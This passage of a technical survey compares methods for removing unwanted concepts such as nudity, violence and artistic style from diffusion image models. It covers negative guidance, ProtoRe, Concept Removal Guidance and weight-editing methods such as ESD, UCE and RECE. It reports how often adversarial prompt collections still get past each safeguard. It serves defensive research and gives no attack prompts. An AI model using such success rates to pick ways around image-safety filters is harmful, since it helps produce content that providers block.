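The matching noise prediction is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)]$, which also takes three model runs per step. Liu and colleagues warned that negation can be ill-defined. For example, "not dark" could mean "bright", but random noise isn't dark either. They therefore always combined the unwanted concept with a wanted one to keep the picture realistic.

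The operator contains two approximations. The first is that it divides by the probability of the concept instead of multiplying by the probability of its absence, $1-p(\tilde c\mid x)$. If one image has a 1% chance of showing the concept and another has a 0.1% chance, the probabilities of absence are 99% and 99.9%, so the exact rule weights the images almost equally. Division gives the second image ten times the weight of the first. If the chances are 90% and 50%, the exact rule gives the second image five times the weight of the first, but division gives it only 1.8 times. Subtraction at a fixed strength therefore pushes too hard when the concept is already unlikely and not hard enough when it is likely.

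The second approximation assumes independence, meaning that once the image is known, the prompt gives no further information about the unwanted concept. This is reasonable for "a blonde girl" without "glasses", since blonde girls may or may not wear them. Dong and colleagues give the counterexample "Mickey Mouse eating ice cream" without "Disney characters". Early in sampling, the image is mostly noise and gives almost no information about Disney characters, but the prompt makes one nearly certain. The pulls towards the prompt and the unwanted concept also overlap heavily, so subtracting one removes part of the other. If the subtraction is weak, Mickey Mouse stays in the image, but strengthening it can damage the rest of the scene.

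Dong and colleagues call the formula above independent concept negation and propose a more general version, dependent concept negation:

$$p(x\mid c,\text{ not }\tilde c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(\tilde c\mid c,x)}$$

Only the denominator changes, to take the prompt into account. This removes the assumption of independence but keeps the division, which is still a problem in the Mickey Mouse case. If the prompt guarantees a Disney character whatever the image looks like, the denominator is 1 for every image, and dividing by it changes nothing. Read literally, the request is a contradiction. Someone has to decide what the user should get instead, perhaps another mouse or ice cream with nobody eating it, because probability theory doesn't determine the answer.

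Models may treat concepts as dependent even when they are independent. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits and asked for combinations such as a cyan 4. When every combination was equally common in training, composing separate predictions for digit and colour gave the right result 98% of the time. When some combinations were more common than others, as in any collection of web images, this fell to 86%, although requesting the full combination directly still worked almost every time. This experiment combined two wanted attributes, but Gaudi and colleagues also single out NOT as an operation that methods based on independence struggle with.

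### ProtoRe: subtraction inside the attention layers

ProtoRe ("prototypical refinement"), which Dong and colleagues built in 2023, moves the subtraction from the finished noise prediction into the network's cross-attention layers, where the text influences the image. It does not calculate the new denominator.

In a cross-attention layer, the network turns the image into a matrix $Q$ (the queries), with one row for each location. It turns the encoded prompt into two matrices, $K$ (the keys) and $V$ (the values), with one row for each token. The layer then computes

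$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad A=MV$$

where $d$ is now the size of the key vectors. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 at each location. The output $A$ mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. For the Mickey Mouse prompt, a location that is turning into an ear would draw mostly on "Mickey", and one near the hand would draw more on "ice cream".

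ProtoRe adds three operations:

1. **Prototype.** Before generating anything, collect prompts that express the unwanted concept, encode them with CLIP's text network, and take the centre of the resulting cluster as the prototype $\tilde c^*$. For a simple object, the encoded name is enough.
2. **Retrieve.** At each sampling step, compute keys $\hat K$ and values $\hat V$ from the prototype, and match them against the queries of the current image. This gives the weights $\hat M=\mathrm{softmax}(Q\hat K^\top/\sqrt d)$ and the unwanted features $\hat A=\hat M\hat V$.
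3. **Refine.** Subtract the unwanted features from the normal output, $A^*=A-\sigma\hat A$, and pass the result on to the rest of the network.

When there are several unwanted concepts, ProtoRe repeats the second operation for each and subtracts them all. Dong and colleagues set the step size $\sigma$ to 1 in most experiments. The user's prompt doesn't have to mention the concept, because the retrieval uses the image. In one example, ProtoRe removed the grapes from an image generated from the prompt "a basket of fruit".

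However, the method does not fully separate wanted from unwanted content. The weights in $\hat M$ add up to 1 at every location, so the layer subtracts something everywhere, even from images unrelated to the concept.

ProtoRe adds attention calculations within each run of the network but doesn't need a third run. Later methods of this general type give a rough idea of the added time. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* found that four of them took 29 to 48 seconds per image on FLUX-dev, compared with 25.6 seconds without negative guidance.

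### How well ProtoRe removed objects

Dong and colleagues tested object removal on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. For each class, they generated 500 images with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" while removing that class, and counted how often a standard image classifier still recognised it (lower is better). They also measured accuracy on the other nine classes (higher is better).

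Dong and colleagues' baselines included Erased Stable Diffusion, Gandikota and colleagues' method, which removes a concept by fine-tuning the model's weights. Another baseline was called composable diffusion, but Dong and colleagues implemented it by replacing the empty prompt with the unwanted concept, which is ordinary negative prompting.

| Accuracy | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | Negative prompting | Erased Stable Diffusion | ProtoRe |
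|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed class, average of ten | 83.8% | 53.0% | 25.6% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| "Church" only | 98.0% | 62.8% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 85.2% |
| Average of the other nine | 82.3% | 51.9% | 19.2% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Surviving classes | 83.8% | not given | not given | 63.2% | 74.3% |

ProtoRe's average of 9.5% is not representative of its results on individual classes. The method removed most classes almost completely, with five of the ten at exactly 0%, but it failed on "church", which the classifier still recognised 85.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues explain that a church fills nearly the whole picture and that their step size was too small to change such an image enough in 50 steps. Every other method also did worse on churches than its own average.

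Safe Latent Diffusion did much worse than plain negative prompting, probably because of how its formula weights the correction. The prompt "an image of a church" is nearly identical to the unwanted concept "church", so the two predictions are close together and the weight on the correction shrinks. The warm-up in most of its settings also lets an object take shape before the correction starts. Dong and colleagues consider the method better suited to retouching details than to removing objects. They also tried adding words such as "without bear" to the prompt, which had almost no effect and left accuracy at about 83%.

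The table's comparison of ProtoRe with Erased Stable Diffusion appears to mix two base models. Dong and colleagues say they used Stable Diffusion 2.1, but their figures for Erased Stable Diffusion are identical to those Gandikota and colleagues had published for version 1.4. Without a safeguard, version 1.4 scored 78.2% and version 2.1 scored 83.8%. Relative to these baselines, Erased Stable Diffusion lost 15.0 points on the surviving classes and ProtoRe lost 9.6. ProtoRe still did less damage, but its lead shrinks from 11 points to about 5.

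The damage also varied with the class removed. Removing "tench", a freshwater fish, with ProtoRe cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 83.2% to 56.6%, while removing "parachute" lowered it by only two points. The average of 74.3% could therefore mislead a provider that wants to block one particular concept.

On I2P, ProtoRe reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%, compared with 19% for both Safe Latent Diffusion and Erased Stable Diffusion. But the figures for Safe Latent Diffusion match its Medium setting, and its Max setting had already reached 9%, roughly the rate of false alarms. ProtoRe also took its prototypes from I2P's descriptions of toxic content, so they matched the test prompts more closely than a provider could expect them to match real users' prompts.

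The paper's own FID scores contradict its claim that ProtoRe preserves image fidelity better than both Safe Latent Diffusion and undefended Stable Diffusion. ProtoRe scored 16.8, only just better than Safe Latent Diffusion (16.9) and worse than undefended Stable Diffusion (14.5) and Erased Stable Diffusion (13.7). The three comparison values again match those Gandikota and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so even the difference from the undefended model may partly reflect a different base model.

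Dong and colleagues found the same timing trade-off as in Safe Latent Diffusion. Starting the subtraction at the tenth step preserved the picture's layout, while applying it during the first steps removed more of the unwanted content but changed the image substantially. They also acknowledge that a single prototype suits an object better than a topic such as violence, whose descriptions range from physical force to psychological harm and have no obvious centre.

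Increasing $\sigma$ removed more of the church, but with a fixed step size, the sampler would also subtract the larger amount from every harmless image. Choi and colleagues' Concept Removal Guidance tries to avoid this by recalculating the strength at each step.

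## Adjusting the guidance at each step: Concept Removal Guidance

A fixed guidance strength can be too strong for harmless prompts and too weak for adversarial ones. When Choi and colleagues tested ordinary negative prompting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it noticeably changed harmless pictures, and 45% of the prompts in one adversarial set still produced nudity. Later methods therefore estimate how strongly the unwanted concept is present, for each prompt or at each step, and set the correction to match.

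### Where the evidence comes from

Koulischer and colleagues' Dynamic Negative Guidance (2025) uses the exact rule for "not", which weights each image by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that it shows the unwanted concept. The resulting correction follows from the gradient

$$\nabla\log(1-p)=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\log p$$

The guidance strength is therefore the odds that the concept is present, $p/(1-p)$. It is close to zero when the concept is unlikely and rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1. The strength is 1 at a probability of 50%, 9 at 90%, 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%, so an error of one percentage point can double the correction. Implementations cap the strength to keep the sampler stable.

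The sampler estimates $p$ by comparing the diffusion model's own predictions over the steps so far. Choi and colleagues argue that this suits a model with a fixed list of classes better than one that takes free text, because "not nudity" doesn't describe any single kind of picture. In their tests the estimate rarely came near 1, so the correction stayed negligible until they raised a temperature setting that strengthens it. High temperatures left some harmless pictures blurred or oversaturated, and capping the correction's strength made it less effective at removing the concept. They also replaced one of the original method's approximations because it worked poorly for them, so their scores are for a modified version.

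SAFREE (Yoon et al., 2025) works on the prompt. It encodes a list of unsafe terms as vectors and finds the subspace they span, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. If a token in the user's prompt lies close to that subspace, SAFREE removes the part of the token's vector that lies inside it. With a single unsafe direction $(1,0)$, for example, a token at $(3,4)$ would move to $(0,4)$. SAFREE also adjusts the image during sampling. Nguyen and Patel (2025) point out in *CGCE* that checking tokens for closeness to unsafe terms can miss a prompt whose words are harmful only in combination.

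Classifier-guided concept erasure (CGCE) runs a small classifier on the whole encoded prompt. The classifier is trained on pairs of prompts, written by a language model, that differ only in whether they contain the concept. If it gives a probability above 0.5 that a prompt contains the concept, CGCE shifts the encoded prompt in small steps to lower that probability, changing the most relevant tokens most. It leaves all other prompts unchanged.

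The classifier detected 99.2% of more than 3,000 nudity prompts and wrongly flagged 7.2% of ordinary COCO captions. A version for T5, the text encoder in several newer image models, detected 99.7% and wrongly flagged 11.3%. At the 7.2% rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would alter the results of about 72,000, although those users would still get a picture. A classifier that reads only the prompt also cannot detect things the model adds unasked, like the grapes in the basket of fruit.

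Na and colleagues take their evidence from the image. Their method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance, first estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The method estimates the final image, $\hat x_0$, by removing all the predicted noise from the noisy image at once. An ordinary image classifier can score this estimate, so no classifier has to be trained on noisy images. The method then calculates how a small change in the encoded prompt $c$ would change the safety score $g$, and moves the prompt in the direction that raises the score: $c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g(\hat x_0)$, where $\rho$ is the step size.

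The method applies the gradient to the prompt because applying it directly to the image can distort the image. A classifier's score usually ranks images correctly, but it is not a true probability, which makes it an unreliable guide for changing the image directly. Working through the prompt means the gradient has to pass back through the whole diffusion network, which explains the method's heavy memory use.

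### The concept-presence score

Concept Removal Guidance, which Choi and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the same three noise predictions as Safe Latent Diffusion to score how strongly the unwanted concept is present. It needs neither a classifier nor a gradient.

The derivation starts from the average of $\log p(\tilde c\mid x)$ over the images that the prompt $c$ would produce. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out a constant, this equals

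$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid\tilde c)}{p(x)}\right]=D\big(p(x\mid c)\,\|\,p(x)\big)-D\big(p(x\mid c)\,\|\,p(x\mid\tilde c)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is high when the prompt's images differ a lot from the model's unprompted output but only a little from images of the unwanted concept.

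In a diffusion model, each divergence becomes a weighted sum of squared distances between noise predictions. At a single step, the quantity to compute is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)\|^2=2\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\cdot\Delta_t+b_t$$

where $\Delta_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ is the usual negative-guidance direction and $b_t=\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)\|^2$ does not depend on the prompt. The value is positive if the prompt's prediction is closer to the concept's than to the unprompted one.

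The full score $S$ at step $t$ combines the current step with the earlier ones:

$$S=\frac{k}{2}\,\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\cdot\Delta_t+b_t\big]+H_t$$

The first part, weighted by the constant $k$, compares the estimates of the finished picture that the three predictions imply. $H_t$ is the evidence accumulated over the earlier steps, computed from the corrected predictions that the sampler used.

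### The smallest sufficient correction

The sampler now looks for the prediction closest to the original one whose score is at most a chosen threshold $\tau$. This has a simple solution because the score is linear in the prediction. A change at right angles to $\Delta_t$ has no effect on the score, so the shortest route is straight along $-\Delta_t$. Subtracting $\omega\Delta_t$ lowers the score by $k\,\omega\,\|\Delta_t\|^2$, and setting that equal to the excess $S-\tau$ gives

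$$\omega=\frac{S-\tau}{k\,\|\Delta_t\|^2}$$

Suppose the score is 5, the threshold is 2, $k$ is 1 and the squared length of $\Delta_t$ is 4. The weight is then $(5-2)/(1\times4)=0.75$. Subtracting $0.75\,\Delta_t$ lowers the score by $1\times0.75\times4=3$, to the threshold of 2. If the score had been 1.9, which is below the threshold, the sampler would have left the prediction unchanged.

The weight grows in proportion to the excess, so errors in the score do limited harm. If the score in the example were 5.5 instead of 5, the weight would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, whereas a tiny error can double the odds in Dynamic Negative Guidance.

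The formula also corrects the prediction when a user types exactly the text of the unwanted concept, a case in which Safe Latent Diffusion does nothing. The prediction for the prompt is then the same as the prediction for the concept. If the threshold is zero and earlier steps are ignored, the weight is one half, so the corrected prediction is midway between the concept's prediction and the unprompted one.

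In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the weight by a factor $\lambda_0$, which they set to 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the worked example, this would subtract $1.35\,\Delta_t$ and lower the score to −0.4, well past the threshold. The published results therefore use a correction almost twice as large as the minimum.

### Results on adversarial prompts

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on four public collections of adversarial prompts for nudity: Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnAtk and MMA-Diff. They counted an attack as successful if the NudeNet classifier gave the image a score above 0.6. The table averages the three versions of Ring-A-Bell. They computed CLIP score and FID on images generated from 1,000 harmless COCO captions. FID compares these images with the undefended model's own, so it measures how much a method changes harmless pictures. MACE, UCE and RECE, like Erased Stable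 Diffusion, are concept-erasure methods that modify the weights.

| Method | Modifies weights | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | no | 91.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | reference |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | yes | 3.9% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.39 | 53.39 |
| MACE | yes | 15.4% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 29.15 | 67.49 |
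| UCE | yes | 14.4% | 29.8% | 12.0% | 36.4% | 30.14 | 63.30 |
| RECE | yes | 7.4% | 37.7% | 15.5% | 69.5% | 30.87 | 58.40 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | no | 75.8% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| SAFREE | no | 46.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 31.11 | 55.79 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | no | 30.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% | 58.4% | 29.53 | 65.37 |
| Negative prompting | no | 19.7% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
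| Dynamic Negative Guidance | no | 20.7% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | no | 1.8% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

Most of the older inference-time methods do worse than the weight-modifying ones, and Safe Latent Diffusion barely works on these prompts. Its Medium setting let through 90.7% of P4D prompts, more than the undefended model did. Concept Removal Guidance does better than the weight-modifying methods on three of the four collections, but on MMA-Diff it let through 16.4% of prompts, more than MACE or Dynamic Negative Guidance did.

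The Ring-A-Bell rates imply about 95 pictures per version, so the new method's lead over Erased Stable Diffusion amounts to only one to three pictures. Its lead on P4D is much more convincing, at 2.6% against 15.2%.

The choice of words for the unwanted concept also favoured the method. Choi and colleagues picked their seven terms, such as "Nudity" and "Erotic Art", by measuring which candidates scored highest on images from P4D and MMA-Diff, two of the test collections. When they used eight words from the chatbot Grok instead, the attack success rate was still only 5.3% on P4D and 4.9% on UnlearnAtk, but it rose to 27.1% on MMA-Diff. With the same words, Dynamic Negative Guidance had a lower rate on MMA-Diff, 22.9%.

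The low FID is evidence of selectivity, although Erased Stable Diffusion had the higher CLIP score, so its pictures matched their prompts at least as well while differing more from the original model's. Tests with other settings show that the selectivity depends heavily on the threshold.

| Method and setting | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Removal Guidance, $\tau=0$, $\lambda_0=1.8$ | 2.1% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 52.05 |
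| Concept Removal Guidance, $\tau=30$, $\lambda_0=1.8$ (standard) | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.05 |
| Concept Removal Guidance, $\tau=45$, $\lambda_0=1.8$ | 6.3% | 4.6% | 21.4% | 31.16 |
| Concept Removal Guidance, $\tau=30$, $\lambda_0=1.4$ | 14.1% | 11.9% | 41.7% | 32.47 |
| Concept Removal Guidance, $\tau=30$, $\lambda_0=2.2$ | 2.8% | 2.6% | 8.3% | 40.43 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, highest temperature tested | 12.6% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 57.25 |

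With a threshold of zero, the method changes harmless pictures about as much as plain negative prompting does. The multiplier matters just as much for safety. Lowering it from 1.8 to 1.4 lets through 42% of the MMA-Diff prompts, while raising it to 2.2 reduces this to 8.3%, with a modest increase in FID. The method's weaker result on MMA-Diff is therefore partly due to tuning, but so is Dynamic Negative Guidance's rate, which falls to 7.9% at a higher temperature. The look-ahead part of the guidance score also matters. With $k=2$ instead of 16, and the threshold reduced in proportion, 39% of MMA-Diff prompts succeeded.

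### Other concepts and newer models

Violence was harder to remove than nudity. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, Concept Removal Guidance cut the attack success rate from 96–99% to 25–30%, compared with 35–40% for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 63–76% for negative prompting. The five words used to describe the unwanted concept, including "Blood" and "Gun", cover only a few kinds of violence.

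The results for artistic style were better. Thirty people chose which of five painters each generated picture imitated. Without a safeguard, they recognised the Van Gogh pictures 83.7% of the time. With Concept Removal Guidance this fell to 25.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while recognition of the other four painters stayed at about 80%. Dynamic Negative Guidance reduced recognition of Van Gogh to 30.4%, but it also reduced recognition of the other painters to 72.4%.

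Choi and colleagues repeated the nudity test on two larger models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.

| Model and method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no safeguard | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | reference |
| SDXL, SAFREE | 43.7% | 23.2% | 17.9% | 55.12 |
| SDXL, negative prompting | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 44.81 |
| SDXL, Dynamic Negative Guidance | 14.6% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 50.34 |
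| SDXL, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 44.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, no safeguard | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% | reference |
| Stable Diffusion 3, SAFREE | 24.5% | 31.7% | 13.1% | 37.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, negative prompting | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% | 35.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Dynamic Negative Guidance | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% | 34.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 35.46 |

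The method remained the safest, or tied for safest, but it no longer preserved harmless pictures better than negative prompting did. On Stable Diffusion 3, this was probably because the threshold was zero. A provider would also have to retune the method for each new model, since SDXL needed a threshold of 75 instead of 30, and Stable Diffusion 3 needed $k=1024$ instead of 16.

Choi and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts designed against this defence may still get through, and that someone has to write a good description of the unwanted concept. The score measures only how closely a picture resembles that description, not how harmful the picture is.

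### Choosing when, where and towards what

*Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) adds a separate control layer to an existing safeguard. It argues that one unsafe text is usually used for too many purposes: to define what to avoid, detect it, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. This works badly when the harmful and harmless parts of a picture are mixed together.

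The added layer compares each possible correction with the direction of the unsafe concept and the direction of the user's prompt. At each step it then does one of three things:

- apply the correction in full;
- remove some or all of the part that lies along the prompt's own direction, then apply the rest;
- add nothing and leave the step to the original safeguard.

From 72% of the way through sampling, it fades out its own correction by up to 85%.

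On MMA-Diff, adding this layer cut the attack success rate from 88.1% to 16.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60.1% to 16.7% for SAFREE. Five doctoral students who looked at the same images without knowing the method judged 15.3% and 13.1% unsafe, respectively, so the improvement does not depend on NudeNet alone. The evidence is weaker for a broader set of seven harm categories. Adding the layer to SAFREE lowered the share of inappropriate images from 15.3% to 8.8% according to a classifier, but from 13.0% to 10.7% according to human raters. CLIP scores fell slightly in every comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

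These rates on MMA-Diff are almost the same as the 16.4% for Concept Removal Guidance, but the two tests are not fully comparable. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports an attack success rate of 62.8% for Erased Stable Diffusion on MMA-Diff, while Choi and colleagues report 24.2%. The two papers' results are close for SAFREE and roughly similar for RECE, so the teams probably set up Erased Stable Diffusion differently. Neither paper explains the gap, which is large enough to change whether weight-modifying methods look competitive.

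In November, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, dealt with the question of what should replace the unwanted content. Their method uses an editable "pack" that divides a concept into families and pairs each with a safe alternative. For nudity, the pack pairs "naked body" with "clothed body" and "sexual act" with "warm hug". During sampling, the method works as follows:

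1. **When.** Measure the cosine similarity between the prompt's direction and the unwanted concept's direction. Once it passes a threshold (0.6 for nudity), switch the guidance on and keep it on.
2. **Where.** Use the cross-attention layers to find which parts of the picture match each family, with both keywords and example images as probes. Assign each location to the best-matching family.
3. **How.** At each location, add a multiple of the safe alternative's noise prediction minus the harmful family's, scaled by how well the location matches.

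The example images help with content that has no obvious keyword. Without them, the average safety rate across the seven I2P categories fell from 73.6% to 65.0%.

Kil and colleagues also changed how the outputs were evaluated. A classifier such as NudeNet counts a ruined picture as safe, since it contains no nudity. They instead used a vision-language model to sort the outputs into safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant, and counted only the first two as successes. The model's labels matched human labels 83% of the time.

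| Share of images | Ring-A-Bell: success | Full violation | Not relevant | MMA-Diff: success | Full violation | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 35.9% | 63.8% | 0.3% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 78.5% | 13.9% | 7.6% | 71.1% | 23.9% | 5.0% |
| RECE | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 79.4% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| SAFREE | 83.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 75.4% | 20.2% | 4.4% |
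| Example-based guidance | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 84.2% | 15.4% | 0.4% |

RECE had no full violations on Ring-A-Bell, which would look perfect in a table of attack success rates, but nearly half of its pictures no longer contained a person. Low rates in the earlier comparison may therefore include some ruined images, for inference-time methods as well as weight-modifying ones. On harmless captions, Erased Stable Diffusion stayed closer to the original model than example-based guidance did, with an FID of 4.91 against 6.31. (The FID scales in the three papers differ too much to compare.)

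### Run time

The times reported for these methods, in seconds per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, come from different graphics processors, so only times from the same processor can be compared fairly.

| Method | Processor | No safeguard | With safeguard | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | L40S | 3.20 | 3.20 | none |
| SAFREE | L40S | 3.20 | 4.67 | 1.5 times |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | L40S | 3.20 | 4.82 | 1.5 times |
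| Concept Removal Guidance | L40S | 3.20 | 4.80 | 1.5 times |
| SAFREE | RTX 3090 | 2.63 | 8.74 | 3.3 times |
| Example-based guidance | RTX 3090 | 2.63 | 14.00 | 5.3 times |

The slowdown for Concept Removal Guidance is consistent with its third prediction per step, which it computes even when the score stays below the threshold. The method's selectivity therefore doesn't make harmless requests faster. Removing nudity and violence together took 6.42 seconds. Example-based guidance needs about 11 runs of the network per step. SAFREE's two very different slowdowns show how much the implementation matters. The layer from *Decoupled Safety Control* added only 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.94 on a faster processor, the H100.

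A provider can recover much of the lost time by taking fewer sampling steps. With 10 steps instead of 50, example-based guidance took 2.79 seconds and reached an average safety rate of 60.2% on I2P, above SAFREE's 54.3% at 50 steps. Kil and colleagues also compared a similarly fast setting with methods applied before the model is used. Example-based guidance reached 60.8% and beat most of them, including UCE (33.8%) and RECE (37.6%), but TRCE, which edits the weights, reached 64.8% with no slowdown.

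## Erasing a concept from the weights instead: Erased Stable Diffusion

Negative guidance repeats the same subtraction at every step of every image. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains the model once to output the result of that subtraction directly. The edited model then samples at its ordinary speed.

### The training target

ESD uses two copies of the network. One stays frozen with the original weights $\theta^*$, and training changes the weights $\theta$ of the other. For an unwanted concept $\tilde c$, the trained copy learns to output a negatively guided prediction:

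$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tilde c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)]$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength. The target amounts to dividing each image's probability by $p(\tilde c\mid x)^\eta$, much like Liu and colleagues' NOT operator. Each training step works as follows:

1. Prompt the trained copy with the concept's name and stop partway through sampling, at a half-noisy image $x_t$.
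2. Run the frozen copy on $x_t$ twice, once with the name and once without.
3. Combine the two predictions into the target.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to bring the trained copy's prediction for the name closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps per concept. They needed no training images, only the name.

Suppose the original model predicts 0.10 without a prompt and 0.13 for the concept. With $\eta=1$, the target is 0.07. If a user asks the edited model for the concept at a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler uses $0.10+7.5\times(0.07-0.10)=-0.125$, where the original model would have used 0.325. Ordinary guidance therefore amplifies the erasure. (This assumes that training hasn't changed the prediction without a prompt.)

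The effect of erasure also depends on which layers are changed. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. This makes it suitable for erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which makes it suitable for erasing nudity. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

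On I2P, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a much larger reduction than Stable Diffusion 2.0 achieved with filtered training data. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 and then 10 increased the reduction in nudity only from 83% to 88% and 92%, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% and 34%.

ESD-x was effective at erasing artistic styles. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be by the same artist as five real works. The original model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly higher than real works by similar artists (3.16). ESD-x reduced this to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompting. Whole objects were harder to erase. With churches, ESD sometimes removed the crosses but not the building.

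*Receler* (2023) uses the same target but trains only small extra layers, placed after each cross-attention layer.

### Editing by formula

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips the training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a token's text vector $c$ into its key and value. They make a list $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a harmless destination $c_i^*$, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. The new matrix $W$ should treat each erased concept as the old matrix treated its destination, and leave the preserved concepts alone:

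$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, and a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W=W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The destination might be "art" for an artist, and it is the empty prompt for nudity. Later versions penalize changes to $W$, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that this penalty also guarantees that the inverse exists. That paper's own method repeats the edit to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

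A small example shows how such an edit can damage other concepts. Suppose the erased concept is the vector $(1,0)$, a preserved concept is $(0,1)$, and a third concept, on neither list, is $(0.8,0.6)$. Because the layer is linear, the third concept's new key is 0.8 times the destination's key plus 0.6 times the preserved concept's key, so it loses most of its old meaning. Adding it to the preserve list would fix this, but the list can't include every concept.

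*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents RECE, which extends UCE. After a UCE edit, RECE calculates which text vector now best represents the erased concept, then erases that vector too. It repeats this for a few rounds and keeps the calculated vectors small to limit damage to other concepts. Gong and colleagues compared how well the methods remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here measures how much the edited model's images differ from the original model's on harmless captions.

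| Method | Editing time | Network weights changed | Exposed body parts on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | none | none | 646 | reference |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | none | none | 354 | 2.60 |
| ESD-u | 3,720 s | 94.65% | 121 | 3.73 |
| UCE | 1.2 s | 2.23% | 186 | 1.82 |
| RECE | 3.4 s | 2.23% | 66 | 2.82 |

RECE removed far more nudity than Safe Latent Diffusion while changing harmless images about as much. It worked less well on men. Detections of female nudity fell from 204 to 8, but those of male nudity fell only from 56 to 10. This is probably because the model associates the word "nudity" mostly with women. In 60 images generated from that word, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male.

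Adversarial prompts succeeded against RECE an average of 48% of the time, compared with 64% for UCE and 66% for ESD. These rates are much higher than most of those Choi and colleagues reported for the same methods, probably in part because two of Gong and colleagues' three tests tuned prompts to the defended model.

### Erasing a hundred concepts

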